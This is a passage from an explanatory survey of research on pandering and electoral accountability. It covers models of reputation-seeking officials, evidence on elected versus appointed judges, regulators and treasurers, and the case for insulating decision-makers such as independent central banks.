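The earlier example of officials choosing between policies A and B also works for fund managers choosing between stocks A and B. A again has a 70 percent chance of being the better investment, but here managers don't know whether they are able. When a manager's analysis favours B, it is right 56 percent of the time, so the client would want the manager to follow it. Results are a rough guide, because the better stock beats the market 60 percent of the time and the worse one 40 percent.

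If the client sees only the result, beating the market raises the estimated chance that the manager is able from 50 to 53 percent, and falling short lowers it to 47. The manager wants the best possible chance of a good result and therefore follows the analysis. Now let the client see the holdings too. If managers kept following their analysis, the client's estimates would be these:

| Stock held | Beat the market | Fell short |
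|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 53% |
| B | 46% | 38% |

A manager who chose stock B and did well looks less able than one who chose stock A and did badly. Managers who care about their reputation will therefore hold A even when their analysis favors B. The client loses the benefit of that analysis and, because everyone holds the same stock, can't use results to tell which managers are able.

Better information about results would prevent this. If the client later learned for certain which stock was better, a manager's reputation would depend only on whether they had chosen it, and managers would follow their analysis even if the client could see their holdings. In an earlier draft, Prat (2002) found that transparency about choices and transparency about results are complements in this sense. Visible holdings would also do no harm here if A and B were equally likely to be better, since able managers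 would then choose A no more often than less able ones. The case for hiding an agent's choices is therefore limited. It fits some existing rules, such as the exemptions in many freedom-of-information laws for material written before a decision.

Even observing the results of an official's decisions can make those decisions worse. Li (2024), in *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision*, notes that Fox and Van Weelden found this when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. An official judged on being right may decide not to evacuate when the chance of a flood is 40 percent, although missing a flood is far worse than evacuating for nothing.

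Li adds a case in which the harm comes through a lobbyist. In this model, able politicians know the right decision, and others depend on evidence from a lobbyist whose aims the public knows. Opposing the lobbyist makes a politician look able, so the lobbyist needs strong evidence to persuade one. If the public will later learn whether the decision was right, opposing the lobbyist does less by itself to make a politician look able, and the lobbyist can persuade with weaker evidence.

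### Pleasing many groups at once

The previous models each have a single principal, but *Pandering and pork-barrel politics* (Maskin and Tirole, 2019) models an official who faces many interest groups, none of which knows how much the official cares about it. The official can give any group a benefit that costs the electorate as a whole more than the group gains. An official who never faced an election would give it only to the groups they cared about most, say 20 percent of all groups. One who badly wants re-election gives it to 50 percent, just enough for a majority.

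A group that receives the benefit has good reason to vote for the official, because the chance that the official truly favours it has risen from 20 to 40 percent. A replacement would be just as wasteful and would have only a 20 percent chance of favouring the group. Groups that received nothing know they are not favourites and vote against the official. Every group draws the right conclusion from what it sees, yet wasteful spending is two and a half times as high as it would be without an election. With taxes unchanged, the extra spending widens the deficit.

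Publishing the total makes no difference if voters already know how much officials like to spend. It can matter if they don't. Suppose half of officials are thrifty and would favour 10 percent of groups, while the other half are big spenders and would favour 40 percent. If each group sees only its own benefit, both kinds of official spend on half the groups. (When the benefit is extremely wasteful there is also an equilibrium in which recipients vote against the official, because receiving anything marks the official as a big spender. Maskin and Tirole name it after Groucho Marx and doubt that it happens.)

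If the total is visible, the outcome depends on how wasteful the spending is. When each dollar is worth less than about 27 cents to its recipients, the thrifty official spends on fewer than 10 percent of groups, because a big spender would be willing to copy 10 percent to stay in office. The thrifty official wins everyone's vote, and the big spender loses. The election makes the thrifty official spend less than they would have with no election. Between 27 and 60 cents, the thrifty official can stay at 10 percent while the big spender spends enough to win a majority, and both win. Above 60 cents, both spend on half the groups, as if the total were hidden.

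The evidence Maskin and Tirole cite is consistent with voters wanting benefits for themselves but restraint overall. Drazen and Eslava found that voters respond well to targeted spending but badly to total spending. In a study of 74 democracies, Brender and Drazen found that larger deficits in election years did not improve incumbents' chances of re-election, and reduced them in established democracies. But an official who wants to look thrifty can cut useful spending or move costs off the public accounts, for example into future pensions and guarantees. Maskin and Tirole expect legal limits on spending to have the same side effects.

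### Candidates who exaggerate

Some pandering could help voters if the alternative is exaggeration. In *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2026) model two candidates who care only about winning. Each has private but imperfect evidence about the best policy and commits to a platform, and voters choose after seeing both platforms.

Suppose voters initially expect the best policy to be 0 on some scale, and this prior is as reliable as each candidate's evidence. A candidate whose evidence points to 4 would honestly propose 2, halfway between the evidence and the prior, and one whose evidence points to 2 would propose 1. Voters can work out both pieces of evidence from the platforms, and their best estimate is (0 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 2, so they elect the bolder candidate, who proposed 2. Each candidate gave the prior half the weight, but it deserves only a third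 when both pieces of evidence are known.

Because the bolder platform wins, honest candidates have a reason to exaggerate. In one equilibrium they propose two-thirds of what their evidence suggests, here 2.67 and 1.33. The best estimate available to voters, 2, is midway between the platforms, so voters have no reason to prefer either. The average squared error of the winning policy is 0.56, compared with 1 if both candidates ignored their evidence and proposed 0, and 0.5 if voters always elected the same honest candidate.

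Voters could do better still if both candidates leaned moderately toward the prior. The winner tends to be the candidate with the more extreme evidence, which is more likely to be an overestimate. A candidate who allowed for this would propose about 0.86 when the evidence points to 2, instead of the honest 1 or the exaggerated 1.33. Kartik and colleagues prove that voters would gain more from this moderate pandering than from any equilibrium in which candidates don't randomize. But it isn't an equilibrium, because voters would still elect the bolder candidate, so each candidate would want to be bolder. The argument shows that a little pandering can be useful, but gives no reason to expect competition for votes to produce the right amount. The argument also depends on candidates having a range of policies to choose from. Heidhues and Lagerlöf found in earlier work that candidates may pander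 when there are only two.

### When pressure helps

*Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2018) uses one model for both the good and the bad effects of wanting re-election. In the model, officials can take an action that makes them look good. Voters always want some of these actions, such as refusing bribes, and more pressure to win re-election makes officials take them more often. But voters want other actions, such as staying out of a war, only in some circumstances, and enough pressure makes officials stay out even when voters would not want them to.

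With a limit of two terms, only first-term officials feel pressure to win re-election. The model therefore also predicts that voters will tend to replace incumbents where this pressure mostly does good and re-elect them where it mostly does harm. Incumbents have an advantage in the United States, Canada and Western Europe, while several studies find a disadvantage in India, Brazil, Zambia and Eastern Europe. Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that elections matter more for restraining corruption in the second group of countries. This pattern is loose support for the model at best, since incumbents may win because they are better known or raise more money, and one study using a different method found neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in Brazil and India.

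Stronger incentives and closer observation are most likely to help when the act that wins voters' approval is nearly always the right one, or when voters see a decision's results before judging it. They are most likely to harm when the right act depends on circumstances voters cannot see and voters are unsure enough about the official that one act could change their minds. The same official can face both situations. A mayor who starts to care more about re-election may steal less from the city but also delay closing a half-empty school it can no longer afford.

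## Do officials decide differently when voters can remove them?

Elected justices on US state supreme courts overturn fewer death sentences than appointed ones do. Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds* gives reversal rates of 11 percent in 15 states that elect their justices and 26 percent in seven that appoint them. The models of pandering would predict this gap, since most voters in such states support the death penalty. But it could also have arisen without any justice considering re-election.

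The cases may differ from state to state. Suppose all justices overturn 10 percent of well-founded death sentences and 40 percent of doubtful ones. If one sentence in thirty is doubtful, as might happen where prosecutors seek the death penalty sparingly, the justices overturn 11 percent overall. If half are doubtful, they overturn 25 percent. The justices may differ too. According to a summary by the Death Penalty Information Center (2025), Brace and Boyea found that in states that elect justices, strong public support for the death penalty produces more conservative justices, who uphold more death sentences. These justices may be following their own convictions. States that elect judges also differ from other states in region, crime and much else.

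Researchers try to hold these things constant by following the same official as an election approaches, comparing officials who can run again with those who are term-limited, or studying officials who stayed in office while their state changed its rules.

Even a clean comparison shows only that elections change decisions, not that officials pander. An official who cuts taxes because voters want lower taxes is doing a representative's job. An official panders only if they know something that would change the voters' minds, and records of decisions seldom show what officials knew.

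### The same judge, early and late in a term

Trial judges in Pennsylvania face a retention election every ten years, in which voters can only keep or remove them. With long terms and no opponents, they should feel less pressure than almost any other elected official. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. They compared each judge's sentences at different times, allowing for the crime, the defendant's record and the state's sentencing guidelines. Judges about to face the voters wanted sentences about three months longer than at the start of their terms. Legal minimums and maximums cut the actual difference to about two months in a typical case, and the median sentence was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon estimate that the approach of elections added between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison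 in these cases.

District attorneys also run for office, but their elections can't explain the pattern, because they serve four-year terms while judges in the same district come up for election in different years.

Huber and Gordon argue that voters know almost nothing about trial judges and that the little news they get is lopsided. Newspapers report when a convict leaves prison early and commits another crime, but they rarely report an excessive sentence. A judge facing an election therefore risks more by being lenient than by being harsh, even in a district whose voters are fairly liberal. Consistent with this, even the judges whose age, sex and background predicted the harshest sentences added about two and a half months to sentences as an election approached.

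Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, used data from the same state commission but found that judges move against their own record before an election, with strict judges becoming more lenient and lenient ones stricter. A judge with a run of severe sentences will usually drift back toward the average anyway, so the evidence for an electoral effect depends on when the shift happens. The two results may be compatible, since Huber and Gordon sorted judges by background and Cohen and colleagues sorted them by past sentences. But Huber and Gordon's result implies that judges want to look tough to voters, while the later result suggests they want to look balanced.

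Evidence from Washington State rules out more of the alternative explanations. Judges there run every four years and may face opponents. *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) examines 18,447 sentences that 265 judges imposed for assault, rape, robbery and murder between 1995 and 2006. Sentences averaged 67 months and grew by 6.8 months, about 10 percent, from the beginning to the end of a judge's electoral cycle. Judges could exceed the state's guideline range only in special circumstances, but much of the growth came from sentences above that range. Such sentences made up about 6 percent of the total, and their share rose by about 3 percentage points over the cycle.

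Most of these judges had no opponent, and 39 of the 456 who filed for re-election faced one in a primary. An unopposed judge is safe once the filing deadline passes in late July. The long sentences stopped then, three months before the elections for governor and attorney general. Sentences given by judges in their last term before retirement did not follow this cycle, although the same judges' sentences had followed it in earlier terms. Berdejó and Yuchtman also found no cycle for less serious crimes, and sentences in neighbouring Oregon did not follow Washington's election calendar.

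It is less clear that the longer sentences were worse. Both pairs of researchers leave open whether judges are too harsh late in their terms or too lenient early on. In national surveys from 1972 to 2006, 83 percent of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough, so a judge who gets tougher may be representing them well. But if a judge would give six years for a robbery just after an election and six years and seven months for the same crime just before the next one, at least one of those sentences is wrong, and which one a defendant gets depends on when he is sentenced.

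An experiment by Roberts and Edwards, which Huber and Gordon describe, gives some reason to suspect that judges were pandering in the later sentences. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer of those who read a more detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. Judges know at least as much as the second group. If they lengthen sentences for voters who know only what newspapers report, they are pandering, but nobody has a record of what these judges privately thought was just.

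### Ten states, and cycles in three

Electoral cycles in sentencing are less common than the early research suggested. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied the same method to about 119,000 severe cases from ten states. They found clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, where other researchers had already reported them. Researchers who looked elsewhere and found no cycles may not have published their results.

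| State | Sentencing cycle | Chance of a challenge | Donors per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Yes | 38% | 34 |
| Pennsylvania | Yes | 34% | 35 |
| Washington | Yes | 32% | 30 |
| Tennessee | Unclear | 37% | No data |
| Alabama | Unclear | 31% | 32 |
| Colorado | Unclear | 27% | No data |
| Kentucky | No | 33% | 6 |
| Georgia | No | 13% | 26 |
| Minnesota | No | 10% | 20 |
| Virginia (appointed judges) | No | 0% | 0 |

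The cycles tend to appear where judges face real competition, but ten states are too few to be sure of the pattern. The measures of competition also sometimes conflict. For example, judges in Kentucky face challengers as often as those in Washington but attract far fewer donors. The figures for the chance of a challenge are not strictly comparable for Pennsylvania and Colorado, where sitting judges have no opponents.

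Competition seems to matter for district attorneys too. *Prosecutor Politics (2021)* reports that prison admissions rise in the years when they run for election, and rise more when the race is contested. The effect is as large as the difference between a typical district attorney and one harsher than 80 percent of colleagues in the state. It shrank between 1986 and 2006, as public opinion on punishment softened, so district attorneys seem to have been responding more to what voters wanted at the time than to a fixed belief that harshness wins elections.

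### Two kinds of judge in Kansas

In 17 of the 31 judicial districts in Kansas, the governor appoints trial judges, who later face a retention vote. In the other 14, judges win and keep their seats in competitive elections. Judges in both groups apply the same state law and sentencing guidelines, and the two groups of districts are similar in politics and size. *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges* (Lim, 2008) used this split to compare the sentences and careers of 243 judges.

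Appointed judges gave similar sentences in liberal and conservative districts. Elected judges chose the most lenient of five sentencing categories 41 percent of the time in liberal districts and 3 percent of the time in conservative ones. Elected judges had more reason to fear removal by voters. In 2000, voters removed almost 16 percent of the elected judges who ran, while no appointed judge lost a retention vote between 1980 and 2006.

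Lim estimated a model of judges' preferences and career choices to separate the effect of elections from the judges' own views, then simulated how elected judges would sentence if they had life tenure. In the simulation, their most lenient sentences became about half as common in liberal districts and more common in conservative ones. The remaining difference between elected and appointed judges came from who the judges were.

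In liberal districts, elections made judges more lenient, which is hard to reconcile with Huber and Gordon's theory that all judges fear looking soft. However, their later work on Kansas found that sentences grew longer before partisan elections, though not before retention votes. The judges Lim studied seem mainly to have been responding to local values. Voters may welcome that, but it means that defendants get different sentences for the same crime depending on the district.

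Appointment can also bring decisions close to what voters want. Lim (2013), in *Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials*, found that it does so by selecting judges with preferences similar to voters'. Election depends more on the fear of losing office, so its effect varies with how much the job is worth. According to Rosado's (2014) slides on the paper, Lim estimated that judges gain about $175,000 from office apart from pay, compared with a salary of about $200,000 over the same period. School board seats carry much less prestige, so the threat of losing one may change decisions less. Lim also found that the risk of defeat can discourage lawyers with good prospects elsewhere from becoming judges.

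### When a state changes how its judges keep their jobs

In *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014) collected more than 12,000 votes by state supreme court justices in about 2,000 death-penalty appeals between 1980 and 2006. The data largely avoid the problems of the raw comparison. Several states changed their selection rules in those years, so the researchers could compare the same justice's votes under different rules.

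Lawyers' organisations had long regarded partisan elections as the worst threat to judicial independence. Canes-Wrone and colleagues expected elections without party labels to be the greater threat on prominent issues. They argued that a party label gives voters some information about a candidate regardless of advertising, while voters without one may hear only an attack on a single unpopular ruling. *Elections and the Quality of Public Officials*, which covers judicial elections in 39 states, supports the claim that voters use party labels. Votes for judges closely followed party loyalties in partisan elections but not in nonpartisan or retention elections.

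Justices in partisan election systems became much more likely to uphold death sentences as public support for the death penalty rose, while those in nonpartisan systems upheld about 80 percent regardless of support. Where barely half of the public supports the death penalty, the same justice was an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence after a state moved from partisan to nonpartisan elections. However, support was never below 60 percent in the states with partisan elections. The estimates imply that the difference shrinks as support grows and disappears at around 75 percent, the average level.

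The timing supports their explanation. These patterns emerged only after 1986, when California voters removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues after a campaign against their votes in death-penalty cases. After that, justices elsewhere could see that they might lose their seats over one kind of ruling. Justices who needed politicians to reappoint them responded to public support much as those in partisan elections did, so taking the decision away from voters did not by itself remove the pressure.

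A death-penalty appeal depends on questions such as whether the trial was fair, and the popularity of the death penalty is no evidence about that. The evidence of pandering is therefore stronger here than in ordinary sentencing, where the law leaves room for judgement about severity. But it doesn't show which votes were mistaken, because justices may have upheld too many sentences after the change or overturned too many before it. In a 2014 article for LSE, the researchers did not say which system is best, but warned that moving to nonpartisan elections would increase public influence on such issues.

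### Counting mistakes without an answer key

Showing that elected justices decide worse requires knowing which rulings were correct. Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum (2013), in *To elect or to appoint?*, tried to infer how often justices were right from the way they voted together. They used nearly 6,000 state supreme court rulings in criminal cases from 1995 to 1998, a figure reported in The Daily Princetonian's *Appointed judges more effective, U. research finds* (2013).

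The method assumes that each appeal has a correct answer in law and that each justice has imperfect information about it. If three unbiased justices read cases independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, all three agree in 52 percent of cases (0.8³ + 0.2³). If each is right 60 percent of the time, they agree in 28 percent. More agreement therefore suggests better information, after accounting for justices who lean the same way in every case. Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how good each justice's information was and how strongly each justice leaned.

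| How justices keep their seats | Chance that the case changes the justice's vote | Chance that the court decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed for life | 60% | 0.1% |
| Appointed, with political reappointment | 48% | 0.1% |
| Appointed, with retention elections | 36% | 0.5% |
| Elected | 37% | 0.3% |

The middle column shows the chance that a justice votes differently than he or she would have knowing nothing about the particular case. By this measure, justices who never face voters pay more attention to the facts. Iaryczower and colleagues also estimated that these justices' information was 39 percent better than that of elected justices. This may be because, as in Maskin and Tirole's model, officials who expect to do the popular thing have less reason to find out what is right.

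Elections may therefore give voters more influence over judges but leave judges with worse information. But the estimated error rates are tiny under every system, and this method treats a mistake that all the justices share as knowledge. The comparison is also between different justices in different states, which brings back some of the inference problem that the other designs were meant to remove. Elected justices leaned more toward overturning lower courts than justices who never faced voters, which is surprising given the raw figures on death sentences.

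People may want elected judges anyway. In a nationally representative survey experiment, Stone and Olson found that respondents preferred elected trial judges to appointed ones (*Elections Improve Support for State Trial Court Judges in the United States*, accepted for publication in 2024). How judges got their seats did not change respondents' views of the judiciary's legitimacy.

### Cheaper electricity, dearer debt

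Electricity customers appear to pay less in US states where voters elect the commissioners who regulate utility prices than in states where politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* that appointment makes utility regulation a minor issue in elections. A voter choosing a governor has one vote to cover schools, taxes, crime and electricity, and few voters decide on electricity, so the governor can choose a regulator who suits the industry and lose little support. When voters elect regulators directly, candidates have only utility regulation to campaign on.

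Besley's survey of this research describes a comparison of 40 states from 1960 to 1997. Households paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices, where voters elected the regulators. In separate work, Smart found that telephone rates were also lower in states with elected regulators.

None of the 40 states changed its system during the period, so this is again a comparison between different places. Besley and Coate allowed for costs and population, but states that elect regulators may be friendlier to consumers for other reasons. If the effect is real, elections may correct a bias toward the industry. Regulators would be pandering if they knew that low prices were leaving too little money for investment in the network, but kept them low because customers would notice a higher bill sooner than an ageing power line. Price data alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

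Evidence on city treasurers, however, favours appointment over election. In a study of 352 Californian cities, Whalley estimates that appointing the treasurer instead of electing one cuts a city's borrowing costs by 19 to 31 percent (summarised in *IOU*, Chicago Policy Review, 2014).

Higher interest costs under elected treasurers are a worse result by anyone's standard, but they are poor evidence of pandering, because no voter wants the city to pay more interest. More likely, voters are worse than a city council or manager at judging financial skill. Patronage is closer to approval-seeking, because the people who get the jobs have a reason to be grateful. Enikolopov (2010), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution*, found that elected officials in US local government use public jobs for political purposes more than appointed ones do.

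### Officials who cannot run again

Many US states limit how long a governor may serve, so at any time some governors can run again and others can't. Besley and Case compared the two groups from 1950 to 1986 in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995). Taxes and spending rose when a Democratic governor could not run again. This result alone is little evidence of whether the decisions were better or worse. Voters may have wanted lower taxes than was wise, or governors who no longer faced reelection may have spent more on things that only they wanted.

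Comparing governors' first and final terms also has a flaw, because a governor in a final term has usually won re-election and so is more experienced and perhaps more able. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, avoided this problem by comparing first-term governors in states that allowed only one term with first-term governors in states that allowed two. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. Among governors who could not run again, those who had been re-elected did better than those in their first term. A governor entering a final term therefore loses the incentive of another election but tends to be more experienced or able, so a simple comparison of first and second terms understates the effect of that incentive.

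Higher growth and cheaper borrowing are gains whatever one thinks about taxes, and they count in favour of elections. Borrowing costs fell when the governor needed votes, but in Whalley's cities they fell when the treasurer did not need them. These findings can both be true because a governor decides how much to spend, which voters can notice, while a treasurer handles technical matters that voters mostly can't.

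The clearest evidence that elections improve officials' conduct comes from a study of corruption. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used government audits of Brazilian municipalities, where mayors may serve two terms in a row. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who could not. Fully informed voters would have approved of this restraint, so it is the kind of discipline that elections are supposed to provide. The researchers found that the difference was not due to second-term mayors' greater experience, which might have made them better at stealing.

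### Presidents who follow the polls

The method of selecting presidents seldom changes, and there have been too few presidents to compare many in their last terms. *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (Canes-Wrone and Shotts, 2004) instead measures how often presidents' budget proposals moved in the direction the public wanted. It compares each president's proposals with earlier polls on whether the government should spend more or less on various issues.

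Presidents were most likely to take the popular side when an election was fairly near and their approval ratings were about average. Those who were very popular or very unpopular felt freer to depart from public opinion. This fits the earlier model, in which officials who want to look able pander in close races. A president early in a term also has time for a policy's results to appear before the vote.

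Presidents also followed opinion more on issues that people knew from daily life. This suggests ordinary responsiveness rather than pandering, because the public is more likely to be right about familiar issues and has more to tell the president about them. Pandering should do the most harm on unfamiliar issues. But we can't tell from budget proposals, as we can from Nixon's tapes, whether a president agreed with the public or gave in to it.

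### Disasters that voters can see

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US counties' votes in presidential elections with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

Flood victims need relief, but governments spend too little on preparation relative to relief. At the estimated rate, moving $1 million from a less useful programme to preparation would save $15 million, though the return would fall as the best projects were finished. Officials who wait for the flood give up that saving but win votes for the relief they provide afterwards.

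This is stronger evidence of a bad decision than most of the research on judges provides, because the researchers estimated the monetary value of the alternative that voters ignored. Voters reward help they can see and overlook the damage that levees prevent. They may do this without any false belief about levees, so the failure differs from that of a popular policy that does not work. An official who knows a levee's value then has little electoral reason to build it, although the evidence on votes does not show how many officials knew that value and how many had never asked about it.

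## What is gained and lost by shielding decision-makers from approval?

The US Constitution lets federal judges keep their office during "good behavior", which in practice means for life. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule in *Federalist No. 78* (1788), arguing that judges who needed reappointment would be too obliging to whoever could grant it. If the people could, judges would show "too great a disposition to consult popularity". He added that permanent tenure would help recruitment, because the few lawyers with enough skill and integrity would not give up a profitable practice for a temporary seat. In *Federalist No. 79*, he argued for protecting judges' pay as well, because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

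Rules like these insulate officials, so that keeping their jobs does not depend on approval. They do not make officials wise or well-meaning, so the case for them depends on the decision and on what else might motivate the official making it.

### Which decisions to insulate

Much of the modern case for insulating decision-makers comes from the election models. In those models, insulation works better when voters know little about the question, as with most technical matters, and when results arrive after the next election. Maskin and Tirole give protecting minorities as another reason.

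Suppose that in 90 percent of cases what the majority wants is also best for the country, while in the other 10 percent it harms a minority more than it helps the majority. An elected official who always sides with the majority is right 90 percent of the time. An official whom voters cannot remove, and who has a 70 percent chance of wanting what is best for the country, is right 70 percent of the time. If the harmful cases rise to 40 percent, the elected official is right only 60 percent of the time and the unremovable official does better. Maskin and Tirole's fuller model gives a similar ranking, and they interpret the US Constitution as a device for moving decisions from elected to appointed officials when minority rights are in danger.

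The protected official in that model answers to nobody and acts on conviction. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* describes a more familiar figure, a senior bureaucrat who still wants approval, but from professional peers and possible employers. They judge the bureaucrat by how well he or she has met the organization's goals, and every improvement in reputation benefits the bureaucrat. A politician gains nothing by doing better than is needed to win re-election.

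Results depend on ability, effort and noise, as in Holmström's model of career concerns. If effort e costs e²/2, and office and reputation are each worth 1, the two officials choose

bureaucrat's effort = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise))

politician's effort = 1 / √(6.28 × (var(ability) + var(noise)))

| Variance of ability | Variance of noise | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
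|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

How hard each official works depends on how much they value the job, so the changes in effort matter more than the levels. Both officials work less when results become noisier, so a task whose results are hard to measure does not automatically belong with a bureaucrat. When ability is more uncertain, the bureaucrat works harder because good results are better evidence of talent, but the politician works less because the election depends more on talent, which effort can't change.

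Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. Voters who did not yet know whether they would be rich or poor would usually let a bureaucrat divide public money too, if they could instruct the bureaucrat to be fair. Politicians prefer to keep that task because it helps them build winning coalitions.

In a follow-up on officials with several tasks, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) favour bureaucrats where politicians would be short-sighted or where vested interests have a lot at stake. They favour politicians where the public's wishes are uncertain and may change, and where a good policy has to fit with other policies and compensate the people it harms. They also find that when politicians choose which tasks to delegate, their choices generally differ from what would be best for society. For example, a politician has good reason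 to delegate a risky task so that someone else can take the blame.

### The pull toward surprise inflation

Monetary policy is the usual example of a task that politicians should delegate, and the best-known argument for this does not involve pandering. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper than planned and firms hire more people for a while. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation gives the public a benefit of 4, while inflation of x percent does x²/2 of harm, whether or not it was expected.

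If everyone expects zero inflation, a government that cares only about the public will choose 4 percent, for a gain of 16 and a loss of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 percent and build it into wages. Nobody is then surprised by 4 percent inflation, so the gain disappears and the loss of 8 remains. Choosing zero at that point would be worse, because inflation 4 points lower than expected would put people out of work, a loss of 16. The public ends up 8 worse off than if the government could have committed to zero inflation in advance.

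Kenneth Rogoff's solution, published in 1985, was to appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who dislikes it twice as much will choose 2 percent, and people will expect 2 percent, so the public loses 2 instead of 8. In this example, an even stricter banker would do better. But Rogoff's model also includes unexpected shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, and a banker who cared only about inflation would respond to them by letting unemployment rise too far. The best choice is therefore a banker who is stricter than the public but still cares about unemployment.

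In the election models, the main danger of insulation was that officials might have different aims from the public, but Rogoff's banker is useful because his aims differ. The argument also applies to an honest government whose voters know everything it knows. A central banker who needed approval would have a further problem, because lower interest rates can help employment before an election while much of the inflation comes after it. The same delay made Nixon's price freeze attractive.

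### Do independent central banks keep inflation down?

Early evidence suggested that independent central banks kept inflation low without hurting growth or employment. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment.

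But Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have had stable prices under any law, and that memory might also explain why they wanted an independent central bank. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that low inflation depends on powerful groups that oppose it, above all the financial sector, and that these groups also secure the central bank's independence. A comparison of 16 countries can't show whether the law or the support behind it kept inflation low.

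Many governments have since changed their central bank laws, so researchers can follow the same country over time. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies. This is better evidence than the early comparison, though a government that has decided to fight inflation may pass such a law alongside other measures that could also lower it.

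In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel counted US presidents' personal contacts with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, between 1933 and 2016. Because contact needn't mean pressure, he used the period before the 1972 election, when Nixon is known to have pressed Fed chair Arthur Burns for easier money, to identify what pressure looks like in the data. He found that such pressure raised prices strongly and for a long time without increasing economic activity. The estimate relies heavily on one president and one Fed chair, but it suggests that legal independence alone may not be enough to shield the Fed. Nixon had no power to dismiss Burns for keeping interest rates high, but Burns needed the president's nomination for another term as chair.

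### What each protection removes

Officials may give in to pressure because they fear dismissal, hope for a better job or want praise. Most protections address only some of these motives.

| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Dismissal over an unpopular decision | Reappointment, promotion, praise |
| Long single term with removal for cause | Dismissal and reappointment | The next job, praise |
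| Staggered terms on a board | A sudden change of majority | Each member's own ambitions |
| Life tenure with protected pay | Dismissal, reappointment and pay cuts | Promotion, praise |
| Independent auditor | Some of the principal's ignorance | All the official's motives |

Staggered terms protect the board as a whole more than its individual members. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president can fill only two seats in four years. An auditor works differently, by giving feedback to the principal.

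Some evidence on removing the threat of dismissal comes from judges. Besley and Payne, cited by Maskin and Tirole, found that workers filed more discrimination charges in US states where judges faced re-election. They attributed this to judges' incentives and thought elected judges were likely to be more generous with damages. Among states with appointed judges, those with life terms had the fewest charges. That fits with secure judges feeling less pressure to be generous, but it doesn't show which judges awarded the right amount.

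Judges with life tenure can still have a reason to seek approval if they hope for promotion. A few judges on the federal courts of appeals have a realistic chance of reaching the Supreme Court. *Courting the President* (Black and Owens, 2016) found that these judges voted more in line with the president's preferences while a Supreme Court seat was vacant, but judges with no real chance of a nomination did not.

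No form of shielding removes a decision-maker's wish for praise. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of Alan Greenspan, who retired after chairing the Federal Reserve but surely still cared what people thought of his record. Praise from experts is usually a better guide than praise from voters, because experts know more. But experts also have prior beliefs, so a central banker who wants economists' respect has some reason to agree with what most economists already think.

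### Slack, different aims and the next employer

Some people will work less once nobody can dismiss them. University tenure is a good case to study because it comes at a known date and research leaves a record. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines. Their publication rates rose steeply and peaked just before tenure. Output then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology.

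Universities grant tenure after a productive spell, so some decline in output would be likely even if tenure had no effect. The difference between fields suggests that the job's other demands matter as well. A biologist with tenure still needs grants to pay for a laboratory, while a mathematician can work without them. Tripodi and colleagues also found that academics did more novel work after tenure and produced fewer highly cited papers. Tenure is partly meant to let academics try unpopular ideas, and most novel ideas fail, so fewer highly cited papers need not mean less effort. The shift to novel work is a weaker explanation for the fall in total output.

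A more serious drawback is that voters are stuck with an official who turns out to want the wrong things. Maskin and Tirole therefore treat the length of a term as a compromise between limiting how long a bad official can stay and saving the cost of replacing people. They also suggest giving politicians somewhat more discretion than judges, because voters can act at the next election on what they learn from a politician's choices but can do nothing with what they learn about a judge.

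Insulation can also leave officials pursuing outdated policies. A study by Christian Schultz, which Alesina and Tabellini describe, found that independent bureaucrats are less partisan than politicians, but voters cannot replace them when a shock changes what the public wants.

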